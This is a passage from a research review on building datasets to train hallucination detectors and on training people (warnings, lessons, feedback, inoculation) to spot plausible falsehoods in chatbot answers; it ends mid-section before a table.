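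Training sets should also exclude implausible falsehoods. One of Kryściński and colleagues' automatic edits turned the football coach Guy Luzon into "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which a reader can reject without knowing anything about Charlton. Swapping whole answers between questions also produces implausible falsehoods. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested a detector that measures how close an answer is in meaning to its source. The detector's false-alarm rate was 0% on a set with swapped answers and 100% on HaluEval, where ChatGPT had written the false answers to sound right.

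Finally, both halves of a pair must go into the same set, whether training or test. Otherwise a learner who remembers that Highway 60 was correct can reject Highway 70 without learning to detect falsehoods. Builders should also hold out whole topics for testing, because a learner may pick up facts from one pair that help with another on the same topic. Lin and colleagues trained detectors on reviews from one conference and tested them on reviews from another, with little drop in performance, but both conferences are about machine learning, so a new subject would be a stronger test.

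### Where the falsehoods come from

Kryściński and colleagues used rules to create training examples for FactCC, a classifier that judges whether a sentence in a summary agrees with the original news article. They first studied the mistakes of summarisation models and found that most involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns. They then wrote a program to make similar mistakes in sentences taken from the articles. The program replaced a name with another name from the same article, or a number with another number. It also changed pronouns and added or removed "not". This produced 1,003,355 examples, of which 50.2% were false.

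Rules take little effort to apply, and the program can record exactly which words it changed. But rules can produce only the errors that someone has defined. Kryściński and colleagues found that most of FactCC's mistakes involved failures of common sense, which people spot easily but which are hard to turn into rules.

A language model can make less mechanical edits. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' model swapped cause and effect, so that raising interest rates caused high inflation instead of responding to it. It also reversed logical conditions, replaced key names and removed essential details. In one example, the original response gives a database command that deletes inactive users. The corrupted version omits the condition and deletes every user, though nothing in the command looks wrong.

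For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write whole false answers to questions. They gave it a question, the right answer and some background, and described four ways to go wrong: contradict the background, misunderstand the question, answer at the wrong level of detail, or draw an inference that the background does not support. ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question. They then asked it which was correct and kept the one it chose, reasoning that it was the more convincing falsehood. They used the same method for dialogues and summaries, producing 30,000 examples in all.

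Instructing a model to write false answers produces many convincing falsehoods, but they all reflect the model's habits and the flaws in its instructions. For instance, the model may write an answer at the wrong level of detail, which can be unhelpful without being false.

Errors that a generator makes without being told to are the most like those readers will encounter. Li and colleagues also collected 5,000 ChatGPT responses to general requests, choosing requests to which it gave inconsistent responses when asked three times. Three people labeled each response, with the majority deciding, and 977 responses (19.5%) were found to contain hallucinations. Because of how the requests were chosen, this figure is not ChatGPT's ordinary error rate.

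*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) explains that it inserts errors because natural ones are infrequent and unpredictable, vary between models and take a lot of labour to label. Crowdsourced labels may not be good enough. Kryściński and colleagues tried crowd workers for their test set, found that they agreed too little, and labelled the sentences themselves. Natural errors also come without a matching true version, so someone has to write one by correcting the wrong detail and leaving the rest unchanged.

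Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, describe a compromise they call semi-natural data, in which the generator makes its own mistakes under conditions that encourage them. For one such dataset, PsiloQA, models answered questions without seeing the passage that contained the answers. This yields many more errors, but over-represents the kind that the conditions provoke.

People can also write falsehoods by hand, as they did for TruthfulQA. A writer can target a specific misconception and make sure that the true answer contradicts it. However, popular misconceptions differ from the invented dissertation titles and wrong dates that generators produce, and writing by hand limits the size of the collection. The version of TruthfulQA with one true and one false answer per question has only 790 pairs.

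Labelled natural errors are the best material for testing how well a detector finds plausible falsehoods in model output, even when there are too few to train on. Edits and model-written falsehoods can supply most of the training set if someone checks them for shortcuts.

### Checking for shortcuts

Researchers can find a shortcut by testing whether a simple classifier can guess the labels without the information needed to judge truth. The classifier might receive only the length of each statement, only the topic, or the answer without the question and source. If the examples are well matched, its AUROC should be close to 0.5. The classifier needs to be simple because a large language model may identify a false answer using facts learned in pretraining, which is not a shortcut.

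Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, ran such a check on 14 datasets. They described each answer by six features: how many negations it contained, whether it began with one, how often it hedged, how many words it had, how long the words were and how varied they were. Their classifier never received the question. These are its results on three of the datasets, and on one of them after repair:

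| Dataset | Who wrote the false answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (questions) | ChatGPT | 0.973 |
| MedHallu (medical questions) | A language model | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | People | 0.715 |
| TruthfulQA, pruned to 476 pairs | People | 0.528 |

In HaluEval, the false answers are recognizable by their length, averaging 11.2 words compared with 2.3 for the right answers. Li and colleagues told ChatGPT to add no more than about five words to the right answer, but it often exceeded that limit, and even five extra words are conspicuous when the right answer is a two-word name.

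HaluEval's questions can still be hard for a judge that does not know about the shortcut. When Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether individual answers were hallucinated, it was right 62.59% of the time. A classifier trained on the labels can do much better by counting words. A dataset can therefore look difficult in tests of existing models and still be nearly useless for training.

*Chainpoll* (2023) pointed out the length gap within months of HaluEval's release and warned that success on such examples would not carry over to natural errors. But HaluBench, a later collection, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval without changing the labels. A dataset of questions about financial filings has a similar gap. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that hallucinated answers in the dataset's 15,443 pairs averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0.

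When people write the examples, different cues give away the true answers. TruthfulQA's questions are about misconceptions, so the true answer is often a denial. Negation was the most useful of the six features in Namjoo and colleagues' classifier, which picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy. It is reasonable for a true answer to a misleading question to contain a negation, but a classifier shouldn't learn from this to trust denials in general.

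Removing a shortcut can require discarding a lot of data. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) describes cutting HaluEval down to equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated answers at every length. This reduced the AUROC of length from 0.970 to 0.500 but left only 1,108 of the 10,000 answers.

Namjoo and colleagues' method, Audit-Prune, is more selective. It trains the six-feature classifier and gives each pair a score:

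b = Σ |β| × |g|

Here β is the classifier's weight for a feature, and g is the difference in that feature between the pair's true and false answers, in standard deviations. The sum includes only features whose difference has the same sign in this pair as in the dataset overall. A pair with a high score strongly reinforces the shortcut. The program deletes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats until the AUROC falls to a set limit. It then restores any deleted pair that would not push the AUROC back over the limit. With a limit of 0.53, it kept 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs.

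To test whether pruning helped, the researchers trained nine classifiers, once on the full set and once on the pruned set, and tested them on 131 new pairs in which the surface features pointed to the wrong answer. Five classifiers did significantly better with the pruned set. One based on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini improved from 43.5% to 58.0%, and one based on Meta's Llama 3.2 3B improved from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still worse than guessing. On 131 pairs written without regard to these features, pruning made no significant difference to any of the nine.

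A check that finds no shortcuts rules out only those based on the features it tested. Namjoo and colleagues note that more complex features might still reveal the labels, and that some shortcuts appear only when a classifier has both the question and the answer. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends comparing every detector with a naive classifier and testing it on a dataset it was not trained on.

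*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers also tend to be longer when models make the errors unprompted, so a length difference between true and false examples is not always an artifact of how they were built. Matching for length therefore removes a cue that could be of some use in practice. It is still worth doing for training, because length cannot show which of two equally long answers is false, and the cue can be added to a detector later if needed.

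### Whether made errors prepare a detector for natural ones

FactCC provides early evidence that a detector trained only on rule-made errors can catch real ones. On 503 sentences from model-written summaries, it reached 74.15% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent sentences. Guessing would give 50%, and classifiers trained on human-labelled data for related tasks got about 52%. FactCC's rules imitated the most common mistakes of 2019 summarisation models, which probably helped. Training a detector for newer models would require edits based on the mistakes those models make.

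In HalluPeer, a recent and more demanding test, Lin and colleagues trained a detector only on inserted errors, then applied it to 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had found 20 errors. The detector caught all 20, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. If each error was in a different review, that means about 250 false alarms, so only about 7% of the flags were correct. With only 20 errors, the result is also statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 83%. Human reviewers made these errors, so the experiment shows that training on synthetic errors transfers to natural ones, but not that it transfers to errors made by a language model.

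Lin and colleagues also tested whether their detectors had only learned to recognize patterns specific to Qwen3-32B, the model that inserted the training errors. When two other models inserted the errors instead, detection scores changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, which is evidence against this. But all three models followed the same instructions, so the test would not have revealed whether the detectors relied on patterns that came from the instructions.

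Other results are less promising. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods, many of which use a model's internal activations. On HaluEval, comparing only the wording of the true and false answers gave an AUROC of 0.98. On RAGTruth, where experts had labelled errors that models made while working from retrieved documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, close to guessing. The researchers trained and tested within each dataset, so they did not measure transfer directly, but their results do show that a high score on constructed errors is poor evidence that a method can detect natural ones.

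Two probes seemed to be exceptions, scoring up to 0.91 on HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat as freely generated output. But about two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, where the false answers are much longer than the true ones. Their wording test scored at chance on HaluBench, but it compares vocabulary and would not necessarily detect a difference in length. Until someone retests the probes on answers of matched length, those scores are weak evidence that the probes detect natural errors.

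*HAD* (2025) introduces detectors trained largely on 11 kinds of synthetic errors, but acknowledges that such data cannot reproduce the full variety of natural cases. Belikova and Rykov likewise warn that performance on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones. Synthetic errors can help train a detector when they imitate mistakes that really occur, but only a test on natural errors can show how much they help.

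### When the learner is a person

These datasets were designed mainly to train programs. People learn from far fewer examples, remember individual facts, and start with expectations about how often a statement will be false. The same pairs can still be used to train people, but how they are presented matters more.

Showing a true statement and its false counterpart side by side draws attention to the detail that differs. It also makes the task easier than ordinary reading, because the learner knows that exactly one of the two is false. The readers in the invented course, with a d′ of 1.10, would pick the false statement from a pair about 78% of the time. On single statements, half of them false, they would be right about 71% of the time with the best possible threshold for calling a statement false. Pairs also give no practice in setting that threshold. It therefore makes sense to use pairs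 for demonstration and single statements for practice and testing. A test should show each person only one half of any pair, as Nahar and colleagues' rotation of answers did.

Li and colleagues found that ChatGPT was worse at recognising false answers when it could compare them with correct ones. They tested a model following a prompt, not people in training, so the result is at most a reason to test side-by-side examples before relying on them.

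Telling a learner only that Highway 70 is wrong teaches them one fact about Kentucky. An explanation that helps them judge other statements has to point out that a road number can be wrong in an otherwise accurate answer and show how to check it. Such explanations are easier to write with a record of the edits. For each corrupted response, Don-Yehiya and colleagues' model described the change and wrote three levels of feedback: that the response was wrong, what was wrong with it, and how to fix it. The researchers used this feedback to help models revise their responses, but a trainer could give people the same three levels in turn.

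Highlighting the suspect words is a lighter form of explanation. In Kryściński and colleagues' experiment, crowd workers judged sentences 21% faster when FactCC highlighted the relevant passages. Agreement between workers rose from 0.16 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Workers may have agreed more because they followed the same highlights, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean they were more accurate.

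Trainers also have to choose the order of the examples. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' model rated each error as easy, medium or hard for a general reader to spot, which would allow a course to begin with the easy ones. Real readers' hit rates would be a better guide than these ratings, which are a model's guesses. Learners who start with glaring errors may come to rely on nonsense and contradictions as cues. True and false items should come in random order, with the halves of each pair far apart.

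The share of false items in training affects the learner's threshold for calling a statement false. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) reports this effect in classifiers. A detector trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the training examples contain hallucinations, overestimated the amount of hallucination in other sets of answers. One trained on RAGTruth's summaries, which contain few errors, underestimated it. People may respond similarly to a course in which half the statements are false. Becoming somewhat more suspicious could help them, but too much suspicion would cause many false alarms where errors are rare.

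Practising only on material with a realistic share of falsehoods would avoid this but take much longer. At a base rate of 5%, a learner has to read about 200 statements to see ten false ones. A course could instead use many falsehoods while explaining what to look for, then finish with a realistic mix and feedback on both false alarms and misses.

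## Training readers: warnings, lessons and practice with feedback

Showing readers a warning is the easiest way to prepare them, since it takes seconds to read and needs no training examples. General lessons about AI take minutes or hours. Teaching people where a particular model goes wrong, or giving them practice with feedback, takes more work for both the learner and whoever prepares the material.

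### Warnings

Nahar and colleagues built a test of a warning into their experiment on subtle and glaring fabrications. For about half of the 419 participants, every ChatGPT answer came with the line "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", modelled on a notice in ChatGPT itself. The others read the same answers without it. The mean accuracy ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

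| Answers | No warning | Warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | +0.02 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | −0.16 |
| Glaringly false | 2.56 | 2.30 | −0.26 |

If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as detection, the warning raised detection of subtle fabrications from 25.28% to 31.76%, and of glaring ones from 48.39% to 57.39%. Ratings of true answers did not fall, and the published statistics rule out a fall of more than about a tenth of a point. The warning therefore seems to have made people slightly better at telling true from false, rather than just more suspicious. But even with the warning, they caught fewer subtle fabrications than the 40% that random ratings would have caught.

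A warning that is the same on every answer does not show which answers are false, so any improvement has to come from knowledge that readers already have. Nahar and colleagues similarly argue that extra motivation does not help people who lack the ability or knowledge to spot an error, and their participants may have been more capable than the general population. The researchers also avoided obscure topics. In one of their subtle fabrications, "white" became a "pale violet hue", which a reader might well doubt after a moment's thought. Thinking longer would not help a reader check an obscure fact such as the year of a stranger's dissertation.

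The warning had less effect on what people did with the answers. With the warning, they clicked "dislike" on 30.8% of answers, compared with 26.6% without it, but they did not like or share false answers significantly less often.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a similar warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three clinical cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had not chosen, and could change their answer. One group also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% of the time with it.

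The most important difference between the two experiments is that the medical students had no clear error to find. Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to include signs of both diagnoses, so a student who thought harder after the warning could still reasonably choose either one. Nahar and colleagues' participants judged answers that were definitely true or false.

The outcome measures also differed. Rating an answer as less accurate is easy, whereas the medical students had already committed to a diagnosis and had to decide whether to abandon it. Very few did, so the warning had little room to reduce the number further. On a scale where 0 means ignoring advice and 1 means adopting it completely, the students gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.15, half the average in earlier experiments of this kind. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's credibility was already near its minimum. The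 advice also always contradicted the student's diagnosis, which may have been enough to make the students wary.

The trial doesn't rule out a useful effect either. Its odds ratio of 1.09 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have roughly halved the odds of a changed diagnosis or more than doubled them. Among the students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it could mean the warning made some students think more carefully without changing their decisions.

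A warning can be more informative if it differs between answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy score based on the average of three other language models. That group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

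The physicians received both kinds of information together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. However, only the case-specific ratings could show which recommendations to distrust. Because these ratings did part of the detecting, the trial does not show whether the physicians would have done any better once the ratings were gone.

### General lessons about AI

A lesson can explain more than a warning, including when a chatbot is likely to be unreliable. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) worked with six members of the public to develop a short lesson on asking ChatGPT about health. They tested it on Australian adults who had used ChatGPT in the past six months and had no university education, and analysed data from 592 of them. One group watched a 3-minute-40-second animation, another looked through seven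 images with the same messages, and a control group saw a government infographic about healthy eating.

Everyone then rated how willing they would be to ask ChatGPT seven health questions, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try"). Four questions asked for general knowledge, such as "What is gout?" The other three asked for personal advice that would normally need a clinician, such as whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for his gout. The researchers also tested participants' knowledge of ChatGPT and measured their trust in it. The mean scores were:

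| Measure | Control | Images | Animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to ask lower-risk questions (1–5) | 3.89 | 3.90 | 3.94 |
| Willingness to ask higher-risk questions (1–5) | 3.12 | 2.69 | 2.42 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0–5) | 3.14 | 3.70 | 4.13 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 3.17 | 2.84 | 2.58 |

A lesson that merely scared people would probably have made them less willing to ask either kind of question. This one made them more selective about which questions to ask, which is encouraging, but no participant had to judge whether an answer from ChatGPT was true. Someone could learn from the lesson that "What is gout?" is a relatively safe question, ask it, and then believe a wrong answer.

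The fall in trust may reflect only a shift in response bias. The knowledge test repeated the lesson's main messages, so it mostly measured whether people had learned them. Ayre and colleagues also point out that people often do not act on their intentions. The animation may have outperformed the images partly because participants had to stay on its page until it ended but could leave the images after 60 seconds.

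The lesson will also need updating because its messages were based on what ChatGPT could do between November 2023 and May 2024. As Ayre and colleagues note, ChatGPT can now include real sources in its answers, so readers also need to know how to judge those sources.

A trial in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who had received much longer training. Their 20 hours covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for the trial, which was designed to measure *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated output uncritically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians,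 the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

Three reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who saw unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% of cases with the planted errors.

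These scores appear to cover all six cases. If so, and if both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% in both groups did.

Physicians in the trial lost 14 points to plausible errors despite this training. The trial doesn't show whether the training reduced that loss, because every participant had received it. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points, in which case the training helped considerably, or the same 14, in which case it had no measurable effect. To measure the effect, researchers would have to assign physicians to training at random, then give planted errors to some of the trained group and some of the untrained group. The trial of traffic-light ratings had the same limitation, because all its physicians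 were AI-trained too.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that combined a lecture on AI's limits with a chatbot exercise. It notes that researchers have done little to evaluate automation bias among medical students who have not yet begun clinical placements.

### Teaching people where a model fails

A more specific lesson covers the kinds of question a particular model tends to get wrong. This suits plausible falsehoods because readers can decide to be careful as soon as they see the question.

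Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, divide the approach into four stages:

1. The researcher runs a model on a set of questions and separates its right answers from its wrong ones.
2. A program looks for patterns among the questions the model got wrong and describes each pattern in words, such as "linear equations in one variable".
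3. The researcher turns the descriptions into guidelines, such as not using the model for linear equations in one variable, then teaches these to people and gives them practice questions.
4. A study measures whether the teaching worked.

A pattern is worth teaching if it accounts for many of the model's errors and the model often fails on questions that fit it. Stringham and colleagues measure these two properties separately. Let D_w be the questions the model got wrong, D_c the ones it got right, and G the group of questions that fit the pattern. Then

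coverage = |G ∩ D_w| / |D_w|

error ratio = |G ∩ D_w| / |G ∩ D_c|

Here |G ∩ D_w| is the number of questions in the group that the model got wrong, and |G ∩ D_c| is the number it got right. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 of them wrong. Three invented patterns might look like this:

| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations | 40 | 20 | 20% | 2 |
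| Problems with several steps | 150 | 450 | 75% | 0.33 |
| Roman numerals | 4 | 1 | 2% | 4 |

The pattern for Roman numerals is reliable but catches hardly any errors. The pattern for multi-step problems catches most errors, but a reader who followed it would also reject 450 right answers. The pattern for linear equations is the best compromise.

The formulas are closely related to the earlier measures of detection. If a reader distrusts every answer in the group and accepts everything else, their hit rate equals the pattern's coverage. For linear equations, the hit rate is 0.20 and the false-alarm rate is 20 out of 800, or 0.025, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. For problems with several steps, d′ is only about 0.5, even though the reader catches far more errors.

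Neither measure has a single correct cutoff. An error ratio of 0.33 means one answer in four is wrong, which might be tolerable in a quiz but not in a medical diagnosis. Stringham and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5, meaning at least one answer in three is wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues (2023) were the first to carry out all four stages. According to Stringham and colleagues, the teaching helped people classify images with an image-recognition model, but it did not improve their accuracy when they used GPT-3.5-turbo to help answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects. Stringham and colleagues considered three possible reasons for the lack of improvement: there were no useful patterns to teach, the program described them badly, or the study measured the wrong outcome.

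They ruled out the first for the models and tests they examined. In the mathematics part of MMLU, GPT-3.5-turbo's error ratio was above 0.5 in every subject. In the health part, two subjects exceeded the cutoff and together accounted for 36.7% of the errors. They also used MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill they require. Five skills met the cutoff for GPT-3.5-turbo and covered 37.6% of its errors. For the more capable GPT-4o, only one skill met the cutoff, and it covered 11.2% of the errors.

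A person who learned GPT-4o's one pattern and applied it perfectly would still miss almost 89% of its errors on those problems. There may be few patterns to teach for a more accurate model unless the researcher lowers the cutoff, which would produce more false alarms. Patterns also differ between models, so a new model needs a new analysis and possibly a new lesson.

The evidence that the program described the patterns badly is stronger. Stringham and colleagues treated the subjects and skills that met the cutoff as the correct patterns and tested how well four methods recovered them. Another language model scored the resulting descriptions from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and its scores agreed closely with a person's on the sample they checked. For GPT-3.5-turbo's errors in the mathematics part of MMLU, Mozannar and colleagues' method, which groups similar questions, scored 2.40.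 Giving GPT-4o all the questions GPT-3.5-turbo got wrong and asking what they had in common scored 4.47. Descriptions that score around 2 are too inaccurate to teach, and those that score 3 often leave out something important.

To investigate the third reason, Stringham and colleagues asked people whether they would use the model for each question, so that they could compare this choice with whether the model had failed. Mozannar and colleagues had measured how many questions people answered correctly with the model's help. That measure can miss a successful lesson, because someone who learns that the model is unreliable on a topic may still not know the answer.

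Stringham and colleagues had participants go through 20 multiple-choice questions and record for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. Participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same 20 questions again in a random order. The questions and descriptions came from Mozannar and colleagues, except for five questions that Stringham and colleagues added to each set, which did not fit any of the patterns taught.

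Eighteen of the 20 participants were better at predicting the model's failures after the lesson (p = 0.0009). On a scale where 1 means every prediction was right, the average gain was 0.20 for participants without graduate-level training in computer science and 0.11 for the rest. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.88, which is conventionally considered large. Judging by the p-value, this d compares the average gain with the spread of individual gains, so it reflects the consistency of the gains more than their size.

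The average hides large differences between subjects:

| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% | +74 points |
| Questions that fit no taught pattern | 0% | 63% | +63 points |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% | +34 points |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% | +32 points |
| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% | none |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% | −19 points |
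| Machine learning | 50% | 8% | −42 points |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% | −52 points |

Accuracy rose in nine subjects and fell in four. The descriptions specifically mentioned eight of the nine subjects that improved. Where accuracy fell, participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions that did not clearly match them. This is a serious weakness, because a person who misapplies a rule can do worse than someone who never learned it. After the lesson, participants predicted the model's performance on moral scenarios correctly only 12% of the time, well below chance.

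Before the lesson, participants' accuracy was zero on questions that fit no taught pattern, which is odd because choosing at random among the three responses should have made them right about a third of the time. The scoring of these questions may have favoured people who had already taken the lesson. If five of each participant's 20 questions were of this kind, improvement on these questions alone would have raised average accuracy by about 0.16. That would account for most of the overall gain and leave little for the questions the lesson covered.

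The study's design also makes it hard to attribute the gain to the lesson. Participants saw the same questions twice, and no control group repeated the test without the lesson. Some of the improvement could have come from reconsidering the questions or guessing what the researchers wanted. The published accuracy figures don't separate correctly predicted failures from false alarms. If the model got most of the questions wrong, participants could have improved just by trusting it less.

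The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, not typical users. Stringham and colleagues had first tried to recruit crowd workers, but a pilot with six people produced nonsensical explanations and misunderstandings of the task. After rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six responses. The researchers could more easily answer questions from the students and their friends, but an online course for the public could not rely on that kind of help.

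The study still shows why the choice of outcome matters. Participants used the same descriptions that had failed to improve people's scores in the earlier study, so poor descriptions cannot fully explain that failure. But the participants never judged an actual answer. Even if the gain is real, it shows only that people can learn when to be cautious. They would still need to check the answer or find it elsewhere.

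### Practice with feedback

People can also learn from examples without being told any rule. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested this with 254 native Czech speakers in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*. Participants practised recognising machine-written text rather than falsehoods, but the experiment is a good test of feedback because it includes a group that received none.

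The researchers took the first 500 words of human-written texts in many genres and had GPT-4o continue each one in the same style. They paired an extract of about 100 words from each continuation with an extract of similar length from the rest of the original, making 672 pairs. Each participant saw 17 randomly chosen pairs, decided which text in each pair a person had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. One group learned the correct answer after every pair, while the other learned their results only at the end. Neither group received advice about what to look for.

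Participants who received immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not and 50% for guessing. For a choice between two texts, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.55 and 0.19. In the feedback group, the odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each trial and more than doubled over the session. The group without feedback did not improve significantly. People who used AI often did no better than those who rarely did, so they seem to have learned little about recognising its writing from everyday exposure.

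Feedback seems to have helped mainly by correcting mistaken beliefs. Participants found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of the pairs, but they tended to assume that a human had written the more readable text. They also expected AI to write in a formal, static style. Feedback weakened both assumptions. Several participants who received no feedback were wrong far more often than if they had guessed at random, probably because they kept following a bad rule.

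Feedback also made people's confidence more accurate. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups, at 4.2 and 4.3. But when participants without feedback were most confident, they were right less than half the time. The feedback group's most confident answers were correct much more often. This matters for any detection training because a reader who feels certain has little reason to check.

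Earlier attempts to train people to recognise machine-written text had mixed results. As Milička and colleagues describe it, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave people one of three short lessons before a test: advice on which cues to use and which to ignore, labelled examples with explanations, or a labelled pair of texts to compare. People did better after all three, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the examples. Clark and colleagues also found that people had more trouble recognising text from GPT-3 than from the older GPT-2, which suggests that lessons based on a model's style can go out of date. In a study by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), immediate feedback did not improve performance.

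These experiments make it plausible that feedback could also correct mistaken beliefs about which features indicate that an answer is true. If readers repeatedly learned that answers with long explanations or links were false, they might stop relying on those features, much as Milička and colleagues' participants came to rely less on readability.

But readers would still need something better to rely on. GPT-4o wrote all the AI texts in the Czech experiment from the same instruction, so participants could learn to recognise recurring patterns in them. Plausible falsehoods have no such patterns, so feedback that only marks an answer wrong may teach readers little beyond that one fact.

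The experiment also gives no indirect evidence that participants became better at detecting falsehoods. Milička and colleagues told GPT-4o that its texts did not need to be factually correct, and they scored participants only on identifying authorship. Recognising machine authorship does not help readers find falsehoods in a chatbot's answers, since a machine wrote all of them.

None of these experiments had people practise judging whether model output was true and compared those who got feedback after each item with those who got none. Pak and colleagues' quiz came closest, but every student got feedback after each question, so the study cannot show whether the feedback helped.

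In a direct test of feedback, two groups would spend the same time judging the same mixture of true and false statements, and only one would receive feedback. Both groups would then judge new statements without help, and the researchers would compare their sensitivity. Feedback that also showed how to check the wrong detail might teach people to look up names, dates and citations even when nothing about them seems wrong. The final test would measure that skill only if participants could look things up and the researchers recorded what they chose to check.

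## What training does to later judgement

A test on the day of a lesson can miss several problems. Readers who do well on it may forget the lesson within a month, apply it too widely, come to believe some of the false examples, or struggle without the help they had during practice.

Psychologists have studied these effects mainly with news and persuasion, so participants judged headlines, social media posts or one-sided articles rather than a chatbot's answers. The closest experiment used an article that ChatGPT wrote, and tested readers about a minute after they finished the material. How far the other results apply to chatbots is partly guesswork.

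### Designing a delayed test

The simplest design tests people before the training and again some weeks later. But scores can change for other reasons, such as practice with the test or a story in the news. An untrained group that takes the same tests shows how much change to expect anyway:

effect = (trained later − trained before) − (untrained later − untrained before)

In an invented example, a lesson raises readers' d′ from 0.5 to 0.9, and a month later it has fallen to 0.7. Untrained readers go from 0.5 to 0.6 over the same month just from taking the tests. The lasting effect of the lesson is therefore 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, half of the trained readers' gain over the month.

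The later test needs new statements, because readers may remember the old ones or have looked them up, and the new statements must be about as difficult as the old. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory*, dealt with both problems by preparing three sets of ten COVID-19 claims, each with five true and five false. They first had 144 other people rate the reliability of a larger pool of claims, then spread claims with similar ratings across the three sets.

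An immediate test can distort the results of a later one, because answering questions about a lesson helps people remember it. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, count such a quiz as extra training. One of their experiments avoided the problem by testing one group immediately, another after about a week and a third after about a month.

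Studies with long delays also lose participants. *Building better conversations* (Cameron, Grage and colleagues, 2026) describes an online course on health misinformation that 116 people in Alaska attended. It reports lasting improvements in recognising misinformation, but fewer than a quarter of the trainees answered the survey three months later, and those who did may have been the ones who benefited most. The study also had no untrained group for comparison, and its survey included only one factual post alongside the misleading ones.

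A good test also measures what people do with the statements. Ma and colleagues asked how willing people were to repost each claim. For chatbot answers, a researcher could give readers a decision, such as choosing between two treatments, and record whether they checked the chatbot's advice and whether they followed it. Readers should take the test without the trainer, the lesson notes or any detection tool used in training, unless they will have the same tool later.

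### Lasting resistance

The best-known attempt to produce lasting resistance is *inoculation*, which the psychologist William McGuire proposed in the 1960s by analogy with vaccination. A trainer warns people that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example of the misleading content, and explains how to refute it. Inoculations deal either with one issue, such as a false claim about the climate, or with a technique that can appear in claims about anything, such as emotional language.

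Maertens and colleagues measured how quickly the effect wears off in five preregistered experiments with a total of 11,759 people. In the first, participants read a message about the scientific consensus that humans are causing global warming, and later saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree. In the second, participants played *Bad News*, a game in which players build a fake-news empire on a simulated social network and learn six manipulation techniques. The other three used a short video about manipulative emotional language. Some participants also had a *booster*, a second session eight or nine days after the first.

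The table gives the difference between trained and untrained people in standard deviations (Cohen's d):

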